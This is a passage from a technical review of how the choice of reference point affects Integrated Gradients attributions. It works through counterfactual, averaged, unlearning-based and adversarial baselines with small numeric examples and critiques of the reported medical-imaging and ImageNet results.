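| (3, 1) | (1, 2), the nearest | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 6 | −1 |
| (0, −5) | (−2, −4), the nearest | 4 | 1 |
| (0, −5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |

With the nearest point, the difference x − x′ is proportional to the weights (2, −1). Each attribution is therefore proportional to the square of a weight and cannot be negative for any input that the network assigns to the class. The two inputs also get identical attributions, although they share only their score. In the second, x₁ is 0 and the whole score comes from x₂, yet x₁ gets four fifths of the credit. These attributions correctly reflect the smallest change that would make the network undecided, but most people who ask why the network scored (0, −5) as it did would want to hear about x₂.

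In a deep network the boundary is curved, and the gradient lines up with x − x′ only at the reference point, so positive attributions are likely but not certain. Morasso and colleagues advise reading the difference x − x′ separately from the average gradient. In the first row, the difference is (2, −1), so x₁ is higher and x₂ lower than at the nearest undecided point, which the attributions alone do not show.

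It is less clear how the guidelines apply to photographs. The search moves along lines between training examples, and the midpoint between a photograph of a sheep and one of a cow is an overlay of the two images, unlike anything in the training set.

### A healthy version of the scan

Geiger and colleagues search among realistic scans for the one closest to the input that has a different diagnosis. The result is a counterfactual, which shows how the input would look if one thing were different. For a diseased scan, it shows the same patient without the disease.

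They first consider an ideal case. Let S be the set of pixels that the disease has changed. A perfect counterfactual, CF*, meets three conditions: its output is neutral, it equals the scan x at every pixel outside S, and the difference C(x) − C(CF*) depends only on the pixels in S. By their first proposition, IG with this reference gives every pixel outside S an attribution of 0, and the attributions inside S add up to C(x) − C(CF*).

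Outside S, the factor xᵢ − CF*ᵢ is 0, so the attribution is 0, and completeness then gives the sum for the remaining pixels. This factor also caused IG to assign zero attribution to a killer whale's black skin, but here it keeps healthy tissue out of the explanation. The proof assumes only that C has a continuous gradient and that CF* exists.

But the proof doesn't use the fact that CF* is healthy. If someone painted the tumour black and left the rest of the scan unchanged, IG would also give every pixel outside the tumour an attribution of 0. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer a healthy version over a painted one. That preference depends on the third criterion, because the painted scan is unlike the training data.

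The definition also assumes that the network relies on the disease. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat them. An image with a healthy lung and the drain still in place would keep its high disease score, so it would not count as a perfect counterfactual. Using it as the reference point anyway would give the drain an attribution of exactly 0 and hide the classifier's mistake.

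### How good does the counterfactual have to be?

Nobody has perfect counterfactuals of real patients, so the second proposition covers approximate ones. For any reference point b,

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ (½L‖x − CF*‖ + G) × ‖b − CF*‖

The left side is the distance between the attributions computed with b and the ideal attributions. On the right, G is an upper limit on the gradient's components along the paths, and L limits how fast the gradient can change from one input to another. Geiger and colleagues assume both limits exist.

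The bound has two parts because changing the reference affects IG in two ways. It changes the factor x − x′ by b − CF*, and the gradients multiply this change by at most G. It also moves the path. At a fraction α of the way to x, the two paths are (1 − α)‖b − CF*‖ apart, so the gradients there differ by at most L times that distance. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives the factor ½.

In a network with ReLUs, the gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so a finite L generally doesn't exist. Even where the assumptions hold, the bound limits only the worst case, so a reference point farther from the perfect counterfactual can give better attributions than a closer one. This happens with the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 2) if the perfect counterfactual is (0, 2), which gives ideal attributions of 2 and 0. The reference point (0, 0) is 2 units from the counterfactual and gives attributions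 of 1 and 1, while (−1, 0) is about 2.24 units away and gives the ideal attributions.

If the diseased area is small, the diseased scan x is also closer to the perfect counterfactual CF* than a black image is. The bound would therefore give a better guarantee for using x as its own reference than for using black, even though every attribution would be 0. Being close to CF* helps only if the reference also lacks the disease.

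Geiger and colleagues tested the trend experimentally, which is more convincing than the bound. They implanted a tumour-shaped object in half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it. For each altered scan, the original is an exact counterfactual. As they moved the reference from the original through generated counterfactuals to a black image, the attributions gradually matched the object's outline less well. They found a similar decline on all three real datasets when they added increasing noise to generated counterfactuals.

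### Experiments with generated counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues generated healthy versions of diseased scans in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They changed the scan's code step by step, for at most 50 steps, until the classifier was 99% confident that the rebuilt image was healthy. The second uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They added noise to the scan, then used the model to remove it while steering the result towards healthy images.

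The two methods have opposite weaknesses. The first stops based on the classifier's output, so, like an adversarial search, it may find an image that fools the classifier but isn't actually healthy. The second avoids this circularity because it doesn't use the classifier, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier's output for the disease is low.

The next table again gives the share of attribution outside the doctor's outline. In the last two rows, the explanation is the pixel differences between the scan and its counterfactual, without IG.

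| Explanation | Pressure maps | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, best reference from the first table | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| IG, autoencoder counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG, diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Difference only, autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Difference only, diffusion | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The gain is clear on the pressure maps, small on the brain scans and close to zero on the chest X-rays, where one of the two counterfactuals did slightly worse than a blurred copy. The main advantage of counterfactuals is consistency, because the best simple reference differs for each kind of image and a user would not know in advance which to pick. Still, even in the best case, at least 60% of the attribution lies outside the outline, far from the ideal in the first proposition.

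Some of the gain comes from where the generators changed the scan. They changed pixels inside the outline 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as pixels outside it, and the diffusion method also includes a step that pulls weakly changed areas back towards the original scan. IG multiplies the gradients by these changes, so its attributions tend to fall in the same places. The changes alone did much worse than IG, so the gradients contribute as well.

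The generated images are also only partly realistic. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's features to measure how far the images were from real healthy ones. For chest X-rays, the diseased images had a distance of 414, and the counterfactuals were only slightly closer, at 348 and 388. For brain scans, the autoencoder reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291 and the diffusion model only to 814, yet the two generators had almost equal attribution scores. This measure of realism does not explain which generator does better.

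Another result raises doubts about the score itself. Geiger and colleagues took the attributions from the black reference, removed everything outside the doctor's outline, and ran deletion tests on the resulting map. If the networks relied only on the outlined regions, this map should have done well, but it did not do well consistently on any of the three datasets. Geiger and colleagues offer two explanations. The classifiers may also use information outside the outline, in which case a map that stays inside it is easier for a doctor to accept but less faithful to the network. Alternatively, removing pixels may have produced unfamiliar images. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

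The method also takes a long time to train. On one graphics processor, training took about half an hour to an hour for the autoencoder and 11 to 41 hours for the diffusion model. After that, generating a counterfactual took an average of at most about 2.5 seconds.

One can also remove information from the network's internal activations rather than from the image. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues do this for concepts such as "red" in *Best of both worlds* (2021). They collect example images with and without the concept and find the direction v in one layer's activations that separates them. If a is the layer's activation for the explained image, the reference is a − λv, where λ sets how much of the concept to remove. The path then runs along v alone, so the concept's score equals the whole change in output between a and a − λv. This avoids having to create a realistic version of the image without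 the concept, but the user must name the concept in advance and choose λ. Schrouff and colleagues also tested black references, white references and references on which the network is maximally undecided, and concluded that the best choice depends on the application.

### Letting the network unlearn the prediction

Choi and colleagues argue that every fixed reference adds an assumption that the network itself does not make, for example that dark pixels are unimportant. Their method, Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations (UNI), instead derives the reference from the network:

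1. *Unlearn.* Compute how the network's weights θ would have to change to increase its error on the explained image x fastest, and take one step of length η in that direction. The result is a second network with weights θ̂ that is less sure of the original prediction.
2. *Match.* Return to the original network and look for a small change δ to the image such that its output for x + δ resembles the second network's output for x. Choi and colleagues call this activation matching, but what they compare are the output probabilities of all classes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The search takes ten gradient steps and rescales δ to a fixed length ε after each one.
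3. *Integrate.* Use x′ = x + δ as the reference point and compute IG with the original network.

The second network is used only to set a target output. It estimates what the original network would output without what it learned about this image. The reference is a nearby image for which the original network gives about that output.

With the published setting of ε = 0.25, this image is very close to the original. A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common size for such networks, has about 150,000 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of total length 0.25 amounts to about 0.0006 per value, roughly a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A person could not see this change, but it lowered the networks' confidence by 70% to 95% on average. Choi and colleagues call the reference featureless, which can be true only for the network. When they applied the method to language models and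 converted the reference back into words, they got the original text.

UNI therefore drops the criterion of no visible signal completely to get a reference that is close to the input and gives a lower output. This makes its reference very similar to an adversarial example. Choi and colleagues compared UNI with other methods on six networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the range across the networks, and higher is better in every row.

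| Measure | UNI | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion score | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| How steadily confidence rises along the path (rank correlation) | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.88 |
| Correlation between attributions and the effect of removing pixels | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Similarity of attributions before and after an attack (rank correlation) | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.14 |

The insertion scores are the strongest result. Over 10,000 images, UNI beat the best comparison method on every network, by 0.05 to 0.13. The steady rise in confidence is less impressive, because the path is extremely short and starts at a point found by searching for low confidence.

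The third row is hard to interpret because the correlations are small and Choi and colleagues took their absolute values, so a method whose attributions had the wrong sign would also score well. For the last row, they altered each image to change its attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. UNI's attributions changed less than IG's, although a rank correlation of 0.3 still means most of the order changed. In this test, two of the six networks, ResNet-18 and a Swin transformer, have identical published figures for every method, which looks like a copying error.

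Choi and colleagues claim that UNI removes every outside assumption except the network's own biases. It removes the choice of a colour or a blur, but it requires choosing the length of the unlearning step (η), the distance ε, the size and number of the search steps, and the starting value of δ. By default, they used η = 1 for all six networks, which have different numbers of weights, so the same step may erase more of the prediction in one network than in another.

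Requiring closeness has the same effect in UNI as in the guidelines of Morasso and colleagues. For the score 2x₁ − x₂, a search that starts at the input can move only along the weight vector (2, −1), whatever the settings. UNI would therefore split the credit between x₁ and x₂ 4 to 1 for every input, including (3, 1) and (0, −5).

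## Does averaging over many reference points remove the dependence?

If every single reference point is arbitrary in some way, one can use many of them and average the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed Expected Gradients, which takes its reference points from a set of data, usually the training set. A missing pixel then stands for the whole range of values that the pixel takes in the data, instead of one value such as black. Write D for the distribution of reference points. The attribution of feature i is

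EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over random reference points x′ from D and random positions α between 0 and 1. For a fixed x′, averaging over α gives IG, so Expected Gradients is the average of IG over all the reference points in D. In practice one estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a reference point x′ from the data and a position α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it by x − x′.
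3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 2), suppose the first draw is the reference point (0, 0) and α = 1/4. The gradient at (0.25, 0.5) is 0.5 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Multiplying by the changes of 1 and 2 gives 0.5 for each feature, while IG with this reference point gives 1 for each. A single draw can be far off, but the errors cancel over many draws.

Erion and colleagues needed an estimate that took little compute because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise a network whose attributions differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. One draw per image was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps. To make heatmaps for finished networks, they used 100 draws per image.

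### What the average changes

With a black reference image, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0. In Expected Gradients, the factor for that pixel is −x′ᵢ, which is zero only when the reference photograph is also black there. Most photographs are not, so the killer whale's black skin can get a nonzero attribution.

Averaging over reference points does not guarantee that a pixel receives credit. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, Expected Gradients gives pixel i the credit wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the pixel's average value in D. Pixels at their average value therefore get 0, whereas with a black reference point it is black pixels that get 0. In a deep network, gradients vary from path to path, so a pixel at its average value can still get credit.

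Averaging also changes completeness, because the attributions now add up to the output at x minus the average output over the reference points (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024, *Integrated Gradient Correlation*). That may not be the difference the user wanted to explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers a bank that wants to know why its new loss forecast differs from the previous one. The obvious reference point is the previous inputs. Averaging over a range of plausible inputs instead explains the difference from an average forecast, which the bank may never have issued.

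Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data. Expected Gradients won 17, mostly by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The reported p-value, 0.00007, is the chance of winning at least 17 of 18 coin tosses. But the benchmarks differ only in which features they keep or remove and what replaces the missing ones, so they are far from 18 independent trials.

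### Choosing a distribution is still a choice

Averaging gives a single answer for x₁·x₂ only after someone has decided how much each reference point counts. The reference points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) give the attributions (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). With equal weights, the average is (1, 1). With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is

x₁: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6

x₂: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4

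Other weights can produce any split between (0, 2) and (2, 0). Even with equal weights, the result depends on which points are in the set. Adding (0, 4), which has attributions of 3 and −1, moves the equally weighted average from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). The average also hides how much the attributions vary across the four reference points, with x₁'s ranging from 0 to 3.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues replace the single reference point with a distribution, then ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?"

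Taking the weights from the training data means nobody has to invent them, but the data's proportions can be just as misleading as an arbitrary choice. In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, Expected Gradients over the applicants gives being male an attribution of only 0.05, the same as KernelSHAP, because no applicant is a woman who lifts well. If such women applied, the attributions would change even if the hiring system stayed the same.

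Averaging is useless for some distributions of reference points. Suppose each reference point is the input plus random noise with mean zero. The mean of xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero, so in a linear model every attribution tends to zero as the number of draws grows. Any heatmap from a finite number of draws would consist entirely of sampling error. More draws help only if the distribution is a sensible one to compare the input with.

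Geiger and colleagues tested both the distribution and the number of reference points on medical images. The table gives the share of attribution outside the doctors' outline, so lower is better. The counterfactuals are generated healthy versions of the same scan.

| Reference points | Pressure maps | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One healthy patient | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy patients | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
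| 50 training images, any diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 50 diffusion counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Going from one reference point to 50 changed the share by at most 0.02. Replacing 50 healthy patients with 50 counterfactuals lowered it by 0.07 to 0.14. On brain scans, Expected Gradients did worse than a plain black image, which scored 0.65. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to other patients' scans being anatomically unrelated to the one being explained, so that the paths between them pass through implausible images.

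Averaging looks better on another of their measures, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the highest attributions pick out the outlined pixels. On brain scans, the area rose from 0.28 with one healthy patient to 0.37 with 50, but this was still below the 0.39 for the black image and the 0.44 for a single counterfactual. So averaging reduces the noise from a randomly chosen reference point, but it works less well than using a relevant one.

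Sometimes the question being asked determines which distribution of reference points to average over. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a reference of zeros. A physicist who wants to know what distinguishes a collision from the background has a good reason to use background events, because comparing against them addresses that question.

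### Weighting the reference points by a fitness score

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, calculate the weights separately for each image. Their method, Weighted Integrated Gradients, works as follows:

1. Compute IG with each reference point.
2. For each resulting map, mask the highest-scored pixels and find how many must go before the class score falls to half its original value. This number is the fitness score D, and a lower D is better.
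3. Give each reference point a weight proportional to 1/D and average the maps.

If three reference points need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 masked pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A binary search finds each D without trying every number of pixels, assuming that masking more pixels always lowers the score. The attributions sum to the output at x minus the weighted average of the outputs at the reference points.

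Tran and colleagues used six reference points: a black image, a white one, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. The comparison method they call Expected Gradients averages over the same six images with equal weights and uses no training photographs. The experiment therefore tests the weights, but does not show whether their own method beats an average over real data.

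Weighting improved the results on all seven networks. The average deletion score fell from 0.058 to 0.043, where lower is better. The overlap score, which measures how well the highest attributions match the object's outline, rose from 0.407 to 0.455. The choice to reduce the class score to half rests on an analogy with the median lethal dose in toxicology, which is a weak justification, but the result doesn't depend on it. The weighted average also did better on every network when the class score was reduced to 30% or 70%.

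The deletion result is partly circular. The fitness score measures where a deletion curve crosses the halfway mark, for the same image and the same network, so Tran and colleagues give the most weight to maps that already do well on a measure very close to the test. The circularity is only partial because the test applies to the averaged map, whose curve could be worse than those of the individual maps. Still, one would expect deletion to improve even if the fitness score captured nothing else.

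The overlap score is more independent because it involves no masking. Its relative improvement averaged about 12%, compared with 27% for deletion. Tran and colleagues also found that, on all seven networks, reference points with better fitness scores tended to place more of their positive attribution on the object. This is evidence that the fitness score selects for something beyond deletion, although a map can match the object's outline without reflecting what the network used.

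How much the fitness weights help depends on the attribution method. Tran and colleagues repeated the comparison with IDGI, a variant of IG that weights each step of the path by how much the output changes there. Averaging equally over the six reference points lowered the deletion score from 0.070 to 0.053, and the fitness weights lowered it only slightly further, to 0.050.

The fitness score also needs a value for the masked pixels, and that value is itself a reference point. The score can also rate only the candidates it is given. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 2), setting the higher-scored feature to 0 brings the output to 0 for all four reference points. They therefore all have D = 1 and equal weights, and the weighted average attribution changes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) when (0, 4) is included.

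### Drawing reference points from the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages IG attributions over reference points drawn from the straight line between a single initial reference point x′ and the input x. Each point has the form x′ + s(x − x′), with s between 0 and 1.

This average reduces to a single integral. IG from the point at position s collects gradients only from s onwards. A gradient at position α therefore counts only for the reference points with s below α. If G(α) is the fraction of such points, the average is

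PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

When s is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, G(α) = α, so gradients count for more the closer they are to the input. One can compute the result with the same evenly spaced steps as IG and the same amount of computation. With m steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with only 1/√m for m reference points drawn at random.

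The total changes too, because the attributions now add up to F(x) minus the average output along the path. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the output averages 3/4 along the path, so x gets an attribution of 1/4 instead of 1. The slope is nonzero only in the first half of the path, where the method gives gradients less weight. Giving more weight to gradients near the input therefore brings back some of the saturation problem that IG solved.

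Kamalov and colleagues also claim that the method reduces the variance of the attributions to a third. The proof assumes that the gradient along the path is a smooth signal plus noise that is equally strong everywhere and uncorrelated between any two positions. The variance is then multiplied by ∫₀¹ G(α)² dα, which is 1/3 when G(α) = α.

But the method shrinks the signal as well. If the gradient is constant, every attribution falls to half of its IG value, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 1/√3, or about 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. Halving all of IG's attributions would reduce the variance even more, to a quarter, without improving them. Path sampling improves the ratio of noise to attribution when the gradient grows steadily towards the input, but in the saturated example f it makes the ratio about 2.3 times worse.

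Kamalov and colleagues added random noise to the gradients of three functions of three variables, matching the proof's assumption. The variance fell to about a third each time, including for x₁ + x₂ + x₃, whose gradient is constant. These experiments confirm the calculation but provide no evidence about the gradients of a trained network.

The variance in the theorem comes from noisy gradients and is separate from the dependence on the reference point, which path sampling barely reduces. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 2), the initial reference points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) give the attributions (2/3, 2/3), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which split the credit between x₁ and x₂ in the same proportions as IG. A black pixel still gets 0 if the initial reference image is black, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ remains.

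### Mixing the input with a default image

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build reference points by combining parts of the input with parts of a default image. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, is modeled on the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it joins a coalition, a group of other features already present. In a coalition's reference image, the features in the coalition have their input values and the rest have their default values.

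The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so Liu and colleagues sample them. In the Shapley value of one of n features, a coalition of k others has weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, and the weights of all coalitions of the same size sum to 1/n. Proportional sampling draws each coalition with probability equal to its weight, so the results can be averaged without further weighting. For each coalition drawn, the method computes IG from the mixed image to the input. For photographs, Liu and colleagues treat a block of 80 × 80 pixels as one feature when building the mixed images, though IG still scores every pixel.

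Their published pseudocode doesn't match this description. It picks a coalition size in proportion to the weight of a single coalition of that size, then picks one of the coalitions of that size at random. This divides by the number of such coalitions twice, once in the weight and once in the random pick. With 12 features, about 89% of the reference points would contain either none of the input's features or 11 of the 12.

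Even with correct sampling, the result is only roughly a Shapley value. IG from a mixed image divides the effect of restoring *all* the missing features among them, while the Shapley value measures the effect of restoring one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy. For the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 2), whether the two methods agree depends on the default values. With the default (0, 0), proportional sampling gives the reference points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the average is (1, 1), which equals the Shapley values. With the default (0, 4), the same procedure gives (2, −1), while the Shapley values are (3, −1).

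Liu and colleagues tested the method on small simulated mazes with 12 or 20 features, where they could compute the exact Shapley values. Its ranking of the features was closer to the exact ranking than those from zero, average or random reference points. On 500 ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels it scored highest had about the same effect as removing those scored highest with a zero or average reference. They still conclude that its explanations are better, mainly because its heatmaps follow the outline of a bird more closely, a kind of judgement Sturmfels and colleagues warned against.

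### Cost and remaining choices

The methods differ widely in the number of gradients they need for one explanation, and each leaves something for the user to choose.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| IG | One per step, usually 20 to 300 | The reference point |
| Expected Gradients | One per draw, for example 100 or 500 | The distribution and the number of draws |
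| Weighted Integrated Gradients | Steps × reference points | The set of reference points, the value for masked pixels and the target score |
| Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients | The same as IG | The initial reference point and how to draw positions on the path |
| Shapley Integrated Gradients | Steps × reference points | The default image, the size of the blocks and the number of reference points |

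Weighted Integrated Gradients also has to run the network repeatedly to compute each fitness score. Tran and colleagues measured 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 seconds for the equally weighted average.

Expected Gradients takes little compute because each draw uses a new reference point and only one position on its path. Lelièvre and Chen computed full IG attributions with 32 steps for each of 32 reference points, which takes 1,024 gradients. With the same number of gradients, Expected Gradients could draw 1,024 different reference points. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), one position per reference point works well because the path is straight, so x − x′ is constant along it and only the gradient varies.

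## How can an adversarial example replace a chosen reference point?

The methods so far all require the user to supply one or more reference points. Others run an adversarial attack on the network and use the resulting example as the reference point. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues advised against doing this with IG, warning that such a reference point can introduce its own artefacts into the attributions. Their example was an altered photograph of a microscope used as the reference point for a picture of an elephant.

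IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the elephant picture's value minus the microscope picture's value. This difference is large where a bright microscope overlaps a dark background, so the outline of a microscope can appear in the heatmap of a picture that contains none.

The outline disappears if the attack starts from the elephant picture itself. The reference point is then x + δ, where δ is the small change the attack makes, and the factor x − x′ is −δ. But each attribution is then a pixel's average gradient multiplied by that pixel's value in −δ, so the attributions depend on how the attack computes δ.

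In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (2021), Pan, Li and Zhu argued that using an adversarial example as the reference point is better than picking one by taste. They see no reason to prefer a black image to white noise if both carry no signal. An adversarial example, by contrast, follows from the network and the input. They define it as the closest altered input that the network assigns to a given other class.

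When adversarial examples serve as reference points, the attribution shows what separates a picture of an elephant from each of the other classes, rather than why the network chose "elephant". The reference point therefore only has to lie on the other side of the decision boundary, and doesn't have to represent missing information.

The definition leaves little to choose once someone has fixed the other class and a measure of distance. But nobody can compute the closest altered input for a large network. For networks built from ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Attacks find an input of another class that may not be the closest, and different attacks find different inputs.

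### Boundary-based Integrated Gradients

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, derive an adversarial reference point from the geometry of decision boundaries. They start with a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and picks one of two classes by the sign of the result. Its decision boundary is flat, and the weight vector w is normal (perpendicular) to it. The gradient is also w, so for a linear classifier it gives the boundary's orientation exactly.

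A ReLU network computes a separate linear function in each region of inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so its decision boundary consists of many flat segments. The gradient at an input describes a real segment only if that segment lies in the input's region. Otherwise, it describes where the boundary would be if the linear function extended beyond that region, and there may be no boundary there.

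A small example shows the difference. Suppose a classifier picks class A when this score is positive and class B otherwise:

s(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 3x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)

At the input (2, 1), the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0), as if only x₁ mattered. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 reaches the boundary, but lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 also reaches it, with half the change. The nearest boundary point is therefore (2, 0), where the normal points along x₂.

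Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is IG with the nearest input of another class, by Euclidean distance, as the reference point. On the path from the reference point (2, 0) to the input (2, 1), x₁ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 3 until x₂ reaches 2/3 and 0 afterwards, so its attribution is 2. IG with the reference point (0, 0) instead gives 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, although the score is 0 at both reference points.

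Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which the plain gradient is good enough. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance near the input, then

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

where x′ is the nearest boundary point and n is the boundary's normal there. This follows at once from the condition, because they take n to be the gradient of the class score at x′.

That last step works for two classes that share one score, but not for networks with a separate score for each class. In such a network, the boundary between classes A and B is where f_A = f_B, so its normal is the difference between the two gradients. For example, if f_A = x₁ and f_B = x₂, the boundary is the line x₁ = x₂ with normal (1, −1), while the gradient of f_A alone is (1, 0). BIG integrates only the gradient of the predicted class's score, so on a network with many classes it only roughly captures the normals.

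The condition suggests that ordinary attributions should be closer to BIG's in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, because their gradients change more slowly. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet, where the distance between IG's and BIG's attributions fell from 17.07 for a standard ResNet50 to 0.69 for a robust one. They conclude that plain IG is enough for a robust network, without the search. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because robust training may also shrink the gradients, and smaller attributions are closer together whatever their pattern.

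### How well BIG's search and heatmaps work

Wang and colleagues approximate the nearest input of another class by running three attacks and keeping the closest result. The first, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the network's error and pulls it back whenever it gets too far from the original. The others are AutoPGD, a variant of PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also penalizes large changes to the image.

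On the standard ResNet50, the search found an adversarial example for 72.1% of the ImageNet photographs. For the other 27.9%, BIG uses the last image that PGD reached. The network still assigns that image to the original class, so the reference point is not an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, the search succeeded 98.7% of the time. The two other attacks reduced the average distance there from 0.412 to 0.120, so PGD alone had stopped, on average, more than three times as far away as necessary.

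The localisation test used 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with a box drawn around the object. The table gives the results for the standard network, and higher values are better. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and AGI is the method of Pan and colleagues.

| Method | Overlap of positive pixels with the box | Share of positive attribution inside the box | Positive share of all attribution inside the box |
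|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| IG, black reference | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

BIG's largest lead is in the last column, which is the weakest evidence of the three because choosing the nearest boundary point as the reference tends to make a pixel's attribution positive whether or not the pixel belongs to the object. Wang and colleagues suggest that BIG's high value there may come partly from the choice of reference point. In the first two columns BIG scores 0.04 higher than IG, and SmoothGrad, which uses no reference point, matches BIG in the second. On the robust network, BIG's lead over IG in the second column is larger, at 0.74 to 0.65.

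They also claim that BIG reduces sensitivity to the reference point. Their evidence is a set of dog photographs in which IG highlights different things depending on whether the reference is black or white. In one photograph, which shows a black dog and a white dog, the network predicted "Labrador retriever". IG with a black reference highlighted the white dog, while BIG mostly highlighted the black one. The prediction changed to "English foxhound" when they removed the black dog by hand, but stayed the same when they removed the white dog.

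This is a better check than judging heatmaps by eye, but it covers only one photograph. The comparison also varies only IG's reference point, not BIG's. Measuring how sensitive BIG is to its reference point would require changing the attack and seeing how much the heatmap changes.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

BIG uses an attack only to find the endpoint, then draws a straight line. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), the method that Pan and colleagues proposed, also collects gradients along the route that the attack took:

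1. Pick a number of false classes at random, meaning classes other than the predicted one.
2. For one false class, start at the explained image and compute the gradient of that class's probability. Take a step d that moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Compute the gradient of the *true* class's probability before moving, multiply it by −d pixel by pixel, and add the result to the attributions.
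4. Move the image by d. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network predicts the false class or the number of steps reaches a limit.
5. Do the same for the other false classes and add up the attributions.

The minus sign is needed because the attack moves away from the explained image, while an attribution measures changes along the path towards it. A pixel gets a positive attribution if moving it towards the false class lowers the true class's probability.

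Pan and colleagues climb toward one false class at a time because descending from the true class gives no control over where the attack ends up. They would ideally reach a point where all classes are equally likely, but the descent usually ends in one particular false class. They use the sign of the gradient because signed steps are less likely to get stuck before crossing the boundary.

They also give a reason for following the attack's route. The last layer of a network is usually linear, so a straight line through the activations just before it should be the most direct way to another class. They expect steepest ascent on the image to follow that line, but the chain rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the activations are (x₁, 2x₂) and the class score is their sum. The most direct route raises both activations equally, but a step along the input gradient, (1, 2), changes them in the ratio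 1 to 4.

Wang and colleagues object that a bent path breaks symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit. In their example, the function is min(x₁, x₂) and the path raises x₁ from 0 to 1 before raising x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit. That path is fixed in advance, whereas AGI derives its path from the network. If two pixels have the same value and are interchangeable for both the true and the false class, they have the same gradients, so they move together and get equal credit. Symmetry can fail when they are interchangeable only for the true class, because a step may then raise one pixel and lower the other, giving them opposite attributions.

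### From false classes to the true class

Pan and colleagues connect AGI to IG through an identity about gradients. A classifier's probabilities sum to 1 for every input:

f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᴷ(x) = 1

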